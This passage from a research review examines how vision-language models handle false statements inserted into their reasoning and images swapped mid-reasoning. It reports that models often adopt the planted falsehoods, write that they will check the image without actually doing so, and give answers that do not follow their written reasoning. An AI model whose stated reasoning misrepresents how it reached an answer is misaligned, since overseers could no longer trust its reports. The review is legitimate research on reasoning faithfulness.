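| Qwen3.5-35B | 54.0 | 73.8 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.0 | 56.6 | 67.7 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.0 | 57.4 | 84.5 | 95.1 |
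| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 61.6 | 88.2 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16.2 | 38.7 | 50.7 | 61.4 |
| Mean | 49.8 | 69.1 | 77.6 | 85.7 |

The baseline for these figures is a little below 100%, because models answer with some randomness and a few questions entered the set by luck. After the neutral sentence, the models still correctly answered 94.3% of the scene questions, 96.0% of the chart questions and 93.6% of the mathematics problems. The false content therefore lowered accuracy on scenes by about 44 points.

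Adoption is a safer measure than recovery when a model scores almost as low after a neutral sentence as after a false one. Averaged results don't show this problem. On the mathematics problems, GLM-4.1V-9B scored 78.9% after the neutral sentence and 75.7% after the false one, so by recovery alone the false sentence did almost no extra damage. However, the model gave the specific answer implied by the false sentence in 17.2% of cases, and a neutral sentence has no way of steering it to that answer.

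Poor image perception does not explain the results either. On scene questions that a model had answered with a probability of at least 0.99, mean recovery was 47.5%, about the same as on all questions. That subset is small for some models (25 questions for Kimi-VL-A3B), but recovery was also only 56.5% on the 544 questions that all ten models had solved unaided.

Recovery rates varied widely between models. Google's Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84.0% of scenes and nearly always on charts and mathematics, while Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered on 16.2% of scenes. So adoption is common in these models, but writing out the reasoning first doesn't make it unavoidable.

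### The same falsehood against a picture and against text

A model might adopt the false sentence partly because it sticks to whatever its reasoning already contains, but whether the evidence against the sentence is a picture or text also seems to matter. Lyu and colleagues replaced each photograph with a description, each chart with its data table, and each page image with the original text of the problem. Mean recovery on scenes rose from 50% to 86%, and Qwen3.5-9B went from 40% to 95%.

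The writers of the descriptions hadn't seen the questions, and their texts contain many distracting details. In one item, a tennis player wears black shorts, and in the false sentence they are blue. The description mentions the black shorts, but also a blue grip, blue netting and a dark blue windscreen. When a description omitted the attribute in question, the researchers added a clause stating it, which happened in 110 of the 500 descriptions for which they kept a record. The advantage of text was 49 points on those and 31 points on the unchanged ones, so the added clauses explain only part of the gap.

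The gap was 9 points on charts and about 9 on mathematics. One likely reason is that these images consist largely of printed words and numbers. Models also recovered from the image more often on these images to begin with. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false number clashes with a printed one and tends to produce an odd result, whereas a red cap is as plausible as a black one. Another possible reason is that the false sentence about a scene usually answers the question outright, so the model can stop there, while a calculation requires other numbers from the image. But the chart results count against this, because models recovered more often when the question asked only for the misstated value (74.4%) than when it required several steps (67.7%).

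Qwen3.6-35B is an exception, since it recovered less often from text than from images on both scenes and charts. In one published example, the false sentence describes a boy's short hair as long. Given the photograph, the model locates the hair, works out its length and answers correctly. Given the text description, it stops reasoning right after the false sentence and answers "long", even though the description begins with "A short-haired blond skateboarder". At least in this case, the model made the mistake because it didn't check at all.

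### Wording, placement and model size

Lyu and colleagues also tried putting "Looking at the image" in front of the false sentence, on half of the items. This lowered recovery in 28 of 30 combinations of model and question type. Recovery fell from 62% to 43% for Qwen3-VL-30B on scenes, and from 85% to 43% for Qwen3.6-35B on mathematics. One problem asks for $x$ in $2^8 = 4^x$, and the false sentence gives the first exponent as 10. MiMo-VL-7B still copies $2^8$ from the image and gets 4 when the false sentence appears without the added phrase, but it works with $2^{10}$ and gets 5 when the phrase is included.

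Writing that they had looked at the image made the models less likely to actually correct themselves, so such phrases are hard to treat as evidence of visual checking. Perhaps this is because, in the models' training text, such phrases usually precede a deduction rather than a second look, though nobody has tested this explanation here.

A different introduction, "The problem gives the following condition", had no consistent effect. On scenes, it lowered InternVL3.5-8B's recovery from 48% to 8% but raised Kimi-VL-A3B's from 17% to 55%.

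The researchers also moved the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's question. On scenes, recovery rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B and from 15% to 62% for ERNIE-4.5-VL, the two models that had adopted the false sentence most often. Recovery fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B, which had been the best at resisting a false sentence in its own reasoning. Deferring to the user is therefore a separate tendency from deferring to earlier reasoning. It is also less clearly a fault, because a user who states that the exponent is 10 may be correcting a misprint, and a model that accepts the correction may still have read the page.

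Larger models recovered more often, but the gain was smaller than their accuracy on images would suggest. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, answered 60% of scene questions correctly with nothing inserted and recovered on 14%. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 80% correctly and recovered on 37%. The 9-billion-parameter model recovered barely more often than that, and the largest, with 35 billion, recovered on 50%. Given text instead of images, the 4-billion-parameter model recovered on 89%.

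### Recovering without mentioning the error

A correct final answer does not show that the model noticed the conflict. Lyu and colleagues had Claude and Gemini independently label 3,000 of the responses. In more than half of the recoveries, the reasoning used the true fact and never mentioned the false sentence (61% by Claude's labels, 55% by Gemini's). Only 21% or 26%, depending on the labeler, openly corrected it. When the model gave the false answer, its reasoning almost never mentioned a conflict.

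As with the mistakes Lanham and colleagues planted in text-only reasoning, a silent recovery may mean only that the model never used the false sentence. Recovery rates are therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the models catch an error. Adoption rates are fairly direct evidence that the models relied on the error.

In 2,914 responses, the reasoning ended on the false answer, but in 742 of these the final answer was correct, typically because the model started the task again after finishing its reasoning. In those 742 responses, the reasoning is a poor account of how the model reached its answer. Correct reasoning was followed by the false answer in only 22 of 24,451 responses.

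### Replacing the image after the model has reasoned

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) created a much larger contradiction than a single sentence. They let a model reason about an image until it reached an answer, then replaced the image with a near-copy with a different correct answer. They added a sentence beginning "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue.

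In one geometry problem, the first diagram marks an angle as 60° and the second marks it as 50°. A model that had calculated with 60° kept using that value after the second diagram replaced the first. In a more successful case, the first image showed a parabola and the second a V-shaped graph. The model wrote that it had misidentified the function, then changed its answer.

The 800 image pairs come in equal parts from four benchmarks that cover charts, geometry, competition mathematics and university-level subjects. Annotators used an image generator to alter the detail that decides the answer and kept the rest as similar as possible. Five volunteers each compared 50 pairs and found the relevant difference every time.

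All 15 models did worse after the swap. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. The first figure is its accuracy when it answers afresh, with no earlier reasoning in the context. (It scored 84.4% on the other image of each pair, and the paper's tables disagree about which score belongs to which image. The fall is therefore either 55 or 50 points.)

Six of the models came in two variants, an instruct model and a thinking model. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

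| Model | Instruct, afresh | Instruct, after swap | Thinking, afresh | Thinking, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 | 46.6 | 76.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 61.8 | 84.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5 | 49.6 | 81.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 | 61.3 | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 63.3 | 29.0 | 79.9 | 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 | 21.4 | 69.8 | 27.4 |

The thinking variants lost more accuracy than the instruct variants in every pair. Shi and colleagues describe them as nearly three times as vulnerable, which holds for the three larger Qwen3-VL models. Over all six pairs, they lost about twice as much on average, 50 points against 24. Kimi-VL-A3B's thinking variant still ended up more accurate than its instruct variant because it started much higher.

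Training a model to reason at length doesn't always make it much worse at this test. Other groups built two more reasoning models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OpenVLThinker-7B and VL-Rethinker-7B. The original instruct model lost 19.3 points, OpenVLThinker-7B lost 21.8, and VL-Rethinker-7B lost 29.3. When the loss is measured against the score on the other image of each pair, OpenVLThinker-7B lost slightly less than the instruct model, 18.9 points against 20.1.

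The amount of contradictory text may explain part of the difference. When Shi and colleagues kept only the first quarter of the earlier reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 67.5%, about twice its score with all of it. Thinking models are trained to write more, so the swap leaves them with more text to overturn. A comparison with Lyu and colleagues' results also suggests that the amount of text matters. In their tests, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking recovered from a single false sentence 65% to 92% of the time, depending on the type of question, whereas after a swap it got only 26.6% right. This comparison is rough because the questions differ.

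Shi and colleagues also conclude that larger models do no better. That is correct for the thinking variants, whose 8-billion- and 235-billion-parameter models scored 36.6% and 34.1% after the swap. Among the instruct variants, though, the larger model scored 61.3% and the smaller one 46.6%, and the larger model's score also fell slightly less.

The errors suggest that the models were continuing their old reasoning rather than misreading the new picture. Before the swap, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking had answered 125 questions wrongly. It got 80 of these wrong again afterwards, repeating the same mistake in 72 cases. The small instruct model's mistakes were more varied, with 95 repeated and 90 new.

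### When the user asks for another look

Shi and colleagues then closed the model's first answer and had a user ask it to check the image again. The old reasoning and the new image were the same as before. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking now scored 85.4%, close to its score without any earlier reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter thinking model went from 36.6% to 67.5%. The models can evidently read the second image with the old reasoning in front of them. After writing that they will check the figure, they mostly don't make use of this ability. (Shi and colleagues found that attention to the image also rises more after the user's request than after the model's own sentence.)

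It is unclear which feature of the request makes the difference. Adding the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, with no text between them, raised the large thinking model's accuracy to only 37.9%. A warning inside its own reasoning that the image had failed a verification check raised accuracy to 47.8%. The model reached nearly full accuracy only when the actual request was in a separate turn.

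When the new image was completely unrelated instead of a near-copy, a change that any look should reveal, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking reacted in only 35.6% of cases after writing that it would check, and in 98.3% after the user asked it to check. The instruct variant reacted in 70.4% and 96.8% of cases, respectively.

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, repeated the test on 16 models and found that a new turn helped less. They gave the model its old reasoning as a finished answer and had the user ask the original question again about the new image. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the new answer in only 22.6% of cases and the old one in 7.0%, leaving about 70% with neither. Being stuck on the old answer therefore can't explain most of the failures to give the new one. Unfinished responses might, since Fan and colleagues limited the length to 256 tokens in at least some of their tests.

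The more recent models in their study were much better at updating their answers. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 gave the new answer in 82% to 88% of cases, and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 did so in 80% to 88%. However, the Qwen models ran with thinking turned off. With thinking turned on, Qwen3.5-35B recovered from only 54% of Lyu and colleagues' false sentences about scenes, so it is not clear that the newer models have solved the problem.

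### Whether a swapped image says anything about ordinary use

Images don't normally change while a model is reasoning about them, so one could reasonably object that a model doesn't need to check for changes. By this argument, missing a change is no more a defect than a person's failure to notice that someone moved the clock while they were reading.

The way Shi and colleagues swapped the images weakens this objection. They ran the whole context through the model again with the new image in place of the old one, rather than keeping the internal state computed from the old image. The model's input therefore contains only one image and a long piece of reasoning that does not fit it. This is the same situation as when a model misreads an image from the start, which happens often. That also explains why the model in the parabola example attributed the mismatch to its own error.

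The researchers chose where to insert the added sentence, which might have affected the results. To check, they swapped the image at points where the model itself had written something like "wait". Such words appeared in 93% to 97% of the thinking models' responses. The results for those models barely changed, going from 36.6% to 35.2% for the small one and from 34.1% to 35.3% for the large one. The instruct variants, which had needed a prompt to reflect, did worse than before. Reflections the model wrote itself were therefore no more likely to lead to a correction than inserted ones.

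Lyu and colleagues' experiment avoids the objection because the image never changes. Its weakness is that the false sentence comes from outside the model, and the model may respond differently to its own mistakes. It could be more likely to keep them, because they arise from something misleading in the image, or more likely to drop them, because it had low confidence in them from the start.

Fan and colleagues therefore also tested errors that models had made by themselves on ordinary benchmark questions. In one condition the model had its wrong reasoning in front of it and continued from a promise to check. In the other it had only the question and the image. The share of errors that it corrected was:

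| Model | With its wrong reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% |

About half of these errors were avoidable, since the model got the question right on another attempt (right-hand column). With the wrong reasoning in view, the chance of a correction fell by 18 to 26 points, and the drop was again larger for the thinking variants. This test is the most realistic, and its result agrees with those of the artificial tests, but it covers only four closely related models.

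In the same study, replacing "let me check the figure again" with a neutral phrase changed the results by less than one percentage point, so the promise to check had practically no effect on whether these models corrected their answers to match the figure. This is good evidence of imitation, at least for this one phrase. Lyu and colleagues did get some improvement from a prompt that referred to the planted claim, so the wording of such a reminder may matter.

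### Which part of the old reasoning does the damage

A model that repeats its old answer might be holding on to the answer or to the observations behind it. Fan and colleagues separated these by deleting different parts of the old reasoning after a swap. They used only questions that a model could answer correctly for both images. To see small changes in preference, they compared how probable the two answers were under the model:

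$$m = \ell(\text{new answer}) - \ell(\text{old answer})$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Deleting the old final answer raised $m$ by 0.07 on average. Deleting the observations, quantities and deductions that supported it raised $m$ by 2.07. If each answer is a single token, the first change multiplies the odds in favour of the new answer by about 1.08, and the second by about 8.

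The effect on what the models wrote was just as large. Compared with deleting an equal amount of other text, deleting the evidence raised the share of new answers by 44 percentage points and lowered the share of old ones by 63. The drop was larger than the rise because some models then gave an answer that fitted neither image.

Merely reversing the order of the sentences that carried the evidence raised the share of new answers by about 6 points. This suggests that the models partly follow the old argument from step to step, since a scrambled argument is harder to follow. "Imitation" is not a very good word for this, because the written steps clearly influence the answer, and critics of unfaithful reasoning usually find that influence missing. It is a form of reasoning, but it starts from premises that the image contradicts, which is a failure of visual grounding.

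Fan and colleagues took cases in which a model had overcome its old reasoning and correctly given the new answer. They then deleted the observations it had just written, leaving the image and the old reasoning in place. The models went back to the old answer 69% of the time. The same deletion produced the old answer only 7% of the time when the context contained no old reasoning. The models seem to have relied more on their written observations than on the image itself.

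### Misleading captions and closed models

All the models so far have open weights, because the main tests involve writing into the model's reasoning, which providers of closed models don't allow. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Shi and colleagues could run only the version with a user's request. It scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% when it answered afresh. Gemini can therefore update when asked, but the open models could too.

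Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found an imperfect way to compare the two groups. They used questions about counting and spatial relations, such as where a cat is relative to a sofa. In one condition, they added a false caption to the prompt ("This is an image where the cat is to the left of the sofa."). In another, they began the model's reasoning with a restatement of the question and the same false claim. For the closed models, they put this false beginning in the prompt and told the model it had to start from it.

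All five open models were trained with RL, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both kinds of misleading text lowered their accuracy substantially. Two of the models, VLAA-Thinker from Chen and colleagues and Vision-R1 from Huang and colleagues, come from the groups that argued over genuine and copied reflection in early 2025. The false beginning affected these two most, driving the probability of the correct option close to zero. RL had not taught them to check claims in their own reasoning against the image.

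Adding a few words of doubt after the caption, such as "but I could be wrong", restored much of the lost accuracy, but the same words reduced accuracy when the caption was correct. The models seem to have responded to how confident the text sounded, whether or not the image supported it. When given "I'm not sure" as an additional option, they seldom chose it, and their accuracy tended to fall.

Some of the open models kept fairly high accuracy when their reasoning began with false text, but they often gave the right answer after reasoning that favoured the wrong option. Zhao and colleagues used other language models to judge whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and found that the most robust models were the least consistent, even on unaltered questions. These models resisted the false text by not basing their answers on their written reasoning. This resembles the 742 cases in Lyu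 and colleagues' data, and it is the opposite of what one would want from a model that is supposed to catch its mistakes in writing.

The closed models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview) lost less accuracy than the open ones. Their answers also agreed with their reasoning more often, and they frequently pointed out that the caption did not fit the image. Gemini-3.1-Pro Preview was the most robust. However, the closed models were still sometimes misled. Given a caption about a bucket, one model reinterpreted a cooler in the image as the bucket to make the image fit the caption.

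This difference is real, but it is hard to tell from these tests how large it is. A false beginning in the prompt is still the user's text, and Lyu and colleagues' results for Gemma-4-26B and Kimi-VL-A3B show that a model can treat the user's claims very differently from its own. Zhao and colleagues also left out the closed models' responses that contained no answer. The open models are small, at about 7 billion parameters, and date from 2025, so size and age may explain part of the gap. But the closed models also did better with the false caption, which was in the prompt for both groups.

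## Measurements inside the model while it reasons

A model that repeats a false statement about an image may not have attended to the image, or it may have done so and followed the text anyway. To distinguish these cases, Shi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues measured how strongly models attend to an image while generating text. Shi and colleagues concluded that models barely attend to a figure when they write that they will check it. Lyu and colleagues concluded that models do attend to the image, often to the right object, but still repeat the false statement.

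### What attention measures

A language model processes each token in a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads, which collect information from the tokens so far. For the current token $t$, a head gives each token $j$ in the context a score $s_{t,j}$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,j})}{\sum_{k \le t} \exp(s_{t,k})}$$

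The weights add up to 1. The head then sums vectors computed from the tokens, each multiplied by its weight. To get a single number for the image, Shi and colleagues add up the weights on all image tokens $\mathcal{V}$ and average over the $H$ heads of a layer:

$$S_{\text{vis}}(t) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} A^{(h)}_{t,v}$$

Both groups report this number for a few middle layers, averaged over about 100 tokens of text.

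Such an average can hide differences between heads. If one head puts 40% of its weight on the image and another puts 2%, the average is 21%, and it would still be 21% if the two heads swapped roles. The weight also doesn't measure what information the head took from a token or whether later layers used it. Some heads place much of their weight on tokens that carry little information, known as attention sinks.

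Low attention to the image is ambiguous too. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so the image's share tends to shrink as the text grows. A head that scored all tokens equally would give 1,000 image tokens 83% of its weight when there are 200 text tokens, but 24% when there are 3,200. The model can also take a visual detail from its own earlier text instead of from the image.

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) plot how the attention of Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking moves, as it reasons, from the image to the reasoning it has already written. They call this a bias, but some shift of this kind would occur in any model that writes a long text.

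Jin and colleagues' count of reflective phrases doesn't have this problem. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark doubts about the image and doubts about the reasoning. Doubts about the reasoning peaked around the middle, while doubts about the image fell from the start. Both kinds became more frequent when the decisive part of the image was covered with a mosaic. The frequency of the phrases therefore depends on the image, so they aren't pure habit. But the models rarely declined to answer even then.

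### Attention after a promise to check

In 100 cases of the image-swap test, Shi and colleagues also compared attention to the image just before and after the model said it would check the figure, and did the same for the user's request. The table averages their scores over the four layers they report for each model. The scores are presumably percentages, since the formula can't give a value above 1.

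| Model | Attention, own promise | Attention, user's request | Accuracy, own promise | Accuracy, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 2.08 → 4.05 | 2.11 → 5.87 | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 2.33 → 4.22 | 1.62 → 5.21 | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 1.03 → 1.86 | 0.99 → 2.73 | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 0.95 → 1.64 | 0.49 → 1.96 | 34.1% | 85.4% |

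The paper describes the effect of the model's own promise as negligible, but the promise raised attention by 72% to 94%. The user's request raised it about twice as much in absolute terms. For the thinking models, part of that difference arises because attention was lower before the user's request than before the promise. After the request, it was only 19% to 23% higher than after the promise.

A difference of that size seems unlikely to raise the largest model's accuracy from 34% to 85% on its own. This seems even less likely because the instruct models' attention was about 46% higher after the user's request than after their own promise, yet they gained much less accuracy than the thinking models did.

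Cause and effect are also hard to separate in these measurements. A model that starts a new answer by describing the image will attend to the image while it does so. Starting over may partly explain the higher attention after a user's request.

Shi and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. They doubled the attention weights on image tokens in every layer and head while the model continued after the swap. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the instruct version, so attention to the image does affect whether these two models correct themselves. But the thinking model scores 76.0% when it answers afresh, so it regained only a little under half of the accuracy it had lost. The instruct model regained about a third.

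### Attention after a false sentence

Lyu and colleagues measured attention in models whose reasoning began with a single false sentence. They fed the recorded responses of four models back through those models and compared the responses that recovered the right answer with those that adopted the false one. If models adopt falsehoods because they stop attending to the image, attention to the image should be much lower in the second group.

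The twelve comparisons between responses that recovered and those that didn't covered four models, each on photographs, charts and mathematics problems. In nine of them, the difference in attention to the image could have been due to chance. In the other three, the responses that recovered had 30% to 36% more attention to the image. One of these was Qwen3-VL-30B on photographs, with 5.5% of attention on the image in responses that recovered and 4.1% in the rest. Qwen3-VL-30B is the only one of the four models from the family that Shi and colleagues tested most.

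For 159 questions about photographs, the researchers also knew where the relevant object was. When InternVL3.5-8B adopted the false answer, its attention was 1.5 times as dense inside the object's outline box as in the rest of the image. When it recovered, the ratio was 3.1. For MiMo-VL-7B, the ratio was slightly higher when it adopted the false answer (3.9) than when it recovered (3.8). Attending to the object evidently isn't enough to stop MiMo-VL-7B from adopting a false answer about it, although in InternVL3.5-8B denser attention to the object was associated with recovery.

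Lyu and colleagues then added "Let me check this condition against the image" after a false sentence worded as a condition of the problem. Averaged over the four models, attention to the image rose, then fell back within about 30 tokens. This happened whether or not the model went on to correct its answer.

A behavioural test that includes closed models suggests something similar. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked models questions such as "What color is the car?" about images with several matching objects. Even with the candidates marked in the image, four of five models committed to a single answer at least 90% of the time. Only Gemini-3.1-Pro usually avoided doing so.

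### Two kinds of doubling

Lyu and colleagues also tried to strengthen attention to the image, and report that it was ineffective. They describe one of their methods as doubling attention weights, following Shi and colleagues, but the two interventions differ in more than the models:

| | After an image swap | After a false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Text that conflicts with the image | The reasoning about another image | One sentence |
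| Models | Qwen3-VL-8B, instruct and thinking | InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B |
| Quantity doubled | Weights | Scores, before the softmax |
| Layers | All | Middle |
| Change in correct answers | +7.9 and +18.2 points | −2.7 and +0.5 points |

Doubling a weight has the same effect as adding about 0.69 to the score before the softmax, whatever the score was. Doubling the score itself can reduce a token's influence. An image token with a score of 1 goes from $e^1 \approx 2.7$ to $e^2 \approx 7.4$ in the numerator of the softmax, so it gains influence, but a token with a score of −1 goes from 0.37 to 0.14 and loses influence. The method therefore increases the existing differences in a head's attention to image tokens, and may even reduce its total attention to the image.

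They also tried an adaptive method that strengthens the image's scores more at steps it rates as risky. Recovery fell by 2.5 points in InternVL3.5-8B and rose by 4.7 in MiMo-VL-7B. The rise is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 8.0 points). Another version, which also weakened attention to text, lowered recovery in both models when the false sentence was worded as a condition. In that test, MiMo-VL-7B reached its length limit on 356 of 750 responses, up from 73.

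The results are therefore compatible. The amount of misleading text, which also seemed to affect accuracy, may explain why they differ. Extra weight on the image may help the model rely on it over a whole chain of misleading reasoning, but after a single false sentence, the model may be failing to compare the sentence with what it sees. The thinking model gained more from doubling that weight, which fits this explanation because it had more text to overcome.

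Attention may also matter more in Qwen3-VL than in the other models. The difference Lyu and colleagues found for Qwen3-VL-30B on photographs gives this some support, but they didn't try to strengthen attention in that model. Alternatively, doubling the weights might have worked where doubling the scores failed. The obvious test is to double the weights in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking after a single false sentence, and in InternVL3.5-8B after a swap.

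Until someone does this, Shi and colleagues' claim that insufficient attention causes the failure is too strong outside their own setting, and so is a general claim that raising attention doesn't help.

### Whether the true answer is still in there

Attention shows where a head collects information, but researchers can also examine the result, the vector that represents a token at each layer (its hidden state). They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from that vector.

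Lyu and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the inserted sentence to distinguish true sentences from false ones. The probes were 74% to 83% accurate, depending on the model and layer. However, most of the false sentences used the word "blue", so a probe could classify many sentences correctly by recognising a colour, even if the hidden state did not encode whether they were true.

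In a harder test, the probes had to predict the true answer when the sentence was false. A predictor given only the false answer would be right 28.8% of the time. The probes reached about 34% for InternVL3.5-8B, which the researchers treat as no better than the baseline, and about 40% for MiMo-VL-7B. On the questions where MiMo-VL-7B adopted the false answer, the probes' advantage over the baseline shrank to about 5 points. This is only slight evidence that the model still represents the true answer at that position while writing the false one.

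They also used the logit lens to convert hidden states at several layers into predictions of the next word. At the end of the false sentence, these predictions almost never distinguished responses that would recover from those that wouldn't. Over the next 32 tokens, the two groups became distinguishable in both models, though in MiMo-VL-7B only in the last few layers. The false sentence apparently doesn't determine the outcome by itself, and what the model writes immediately afterwards may matter.

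### How early a model settles on its answer

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, followed the answer itself through the reasoning of 18 VLMs. They had each model reason about multiple-choice questions in at most five steps. After each step, they cut the reasoning off, added "Answer:" and read the probability of each option. If $x$ is the image with its question and $c_{1:t}$ the first $t$ steps, the probability of option $y$ is

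$$P_t(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, c_{1:t})}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, c_{1:t})}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. $P_0$ is the probability before any reasoning. A model has committed at the first step from which its preferred option no longer changes.

The models often committed to an answer very early. With no limit on the number of steps, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct committed after 1.3 steps on average when its final answer was correct, and in at least half of these cases it already preferred that answer before reasoning. The thinking version took longer, averaging 4.8 steps, with a median of 6. When its final answer was wrong, the median was only 1, so it tended to reconsider less before wrong answers than before correct ones.

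One published example looks very much like an argument written to fit an answer. Two lines cross, one angle is 50°, and the question asks for the opposite angle, which is also 50°. Before reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking ranks the correct option highest. In its first step, it writes only that the problem is about two intersecting lines, yet after this step it ranks 130° highest. It then writes that the angles are adjacent and add up to 180°, which is false but leads to 130°.

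Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly reinforces an early choice. Part of their evidence is that the probability of the correct option rises over the steps when the final answer is correct and falls when it is wrong. Grouping responses by their final answer would produce some of this pattern even if the probabilities moved at random. The correct responses are by definition those in which the correct option ended with the highest probability. The early timing of the choice is more informative than this pattern.

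They also counted how often reasoning changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table gives the results for 436 geometry problems, each shown once with a full written description next to the diagram and once with all the text inside the image.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Right before and after | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, full description | 242 | 30 | 96 | 68 |
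| Instruct, image only | 106 | 47 | 146 | 137 |
| Thinking, full description | 122 | 5 | 185 | 124 |
| Thinking, image only | 92 | 16 | 162 | 166 |

These results show that the models' reasoning contributes to their answers. With the full description, the thinking model answered 307 problems correctly, including 185 it had answered wrongly before reasoning. Its first answers were right only 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Calling such an answer a commitment is misleading, since the model had hardly begun to solve the problem.

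The instruct model also corrected 96 of its 164 wrong first answers. It was less reliable when everything was in the image, where reasoning corrected 52% of its wrong answers but spoiled 31% of its right ones. (The paper's text says that instruct models gain most from reasoning in this condition, but these counts show the reverse for this model.)

How much the later steps contribute depends on the task. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the thinking models' accuracy on geometry rose steadily with the amount of reasoning kept. On ScienceQA, a set of illustrated school science questions, most models were already accurate after little or no reasoning, and the remaining steps made little difference. Much of the reasoning text on ScienceQA may well be unnecessary for the answer.

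Even then, the later text can be useful when a model's top answer stays the same. If the right option starts with the highest probability, at 0.4, and reaches 0.95 after a calculation, the model counts as "committed" from the start, but the calculation has made its answer far more reliable. Cutting off the end of the text also misses some kinds of dependence. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, deleting a model's recent observations often made it return to its old answer.

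A model's success can be partly predictable even before it writes anything. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from this stage to predict whether the model would answer a factual question about an image correctly. But the probes may be detecting how hard the question is, so their accuracy doesn't mean that the model has already chosen an answer.

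### Probes for answers that may not depend on the image

A model might also attend to an image and then give the answer it would have given without one. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the hidden states of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. A mirage is a confident description of an image that nobody supplied, and they asked whether something similar happens when an image is supplied.

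They had no direct way to recognise such cases, so they ran each question with and without its image and compared the responses. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer in the run without the image, they labelled the response given with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out responses that fit neither description.

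Comparing a model's responses with and without an image is a poor way to measure whether it used the image. If a model answers "no pneumonia" both with and without a chest X-ray, it may have ignored the X-ray, or it may have examined it and found that its default answer was right. A model that declines to answer without an image may still misuse the image when it gets one.

To keep the probes from relying on the topic of a question, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs of versions with opposite labels. They trained probes on these pairs and also trained a simple classifier that saw only the text of the responses. The table shows accuracy over three benchmarks, two of them medical. Guessing would score about 50%.

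| Method | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Linear probe, run with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Linear probe, difference between the two runs | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The relevant linear probe, the one on the run with the image, beats the text classifier by 7 to 9 points. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about the label that simple word counts miss. But when the researchers trained on all labelled responses instead of the matched pairs, the text classifier did better than this probe for both models.

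The much higher figures in the last row are weaker evidence than they seem, because these probes receive the hidden states from the run with the image minus those from the run without it, and the label comes from comparing the same two runs. If one response describes a scan and the other says there is no scan, their hidden states will differ for that reason alone.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms something like a false image internally, and in the other it answers from patterns in the question. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions that usually can't be answered from the text. But benchmarks differ in many ways, and the researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis and acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so testing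 the idea would require changing the hidden states and seeing whether the answers change.

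## Teaching models to catch their own mistakes

Models may fail to catch errors because their training rarely includes examples of errors being caught. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna argue in *See, Think, Learn* that a model trained only on rationales with correct answers sees only successful reasoning, which hurts it on problems where it must tell good reasoning from bad.

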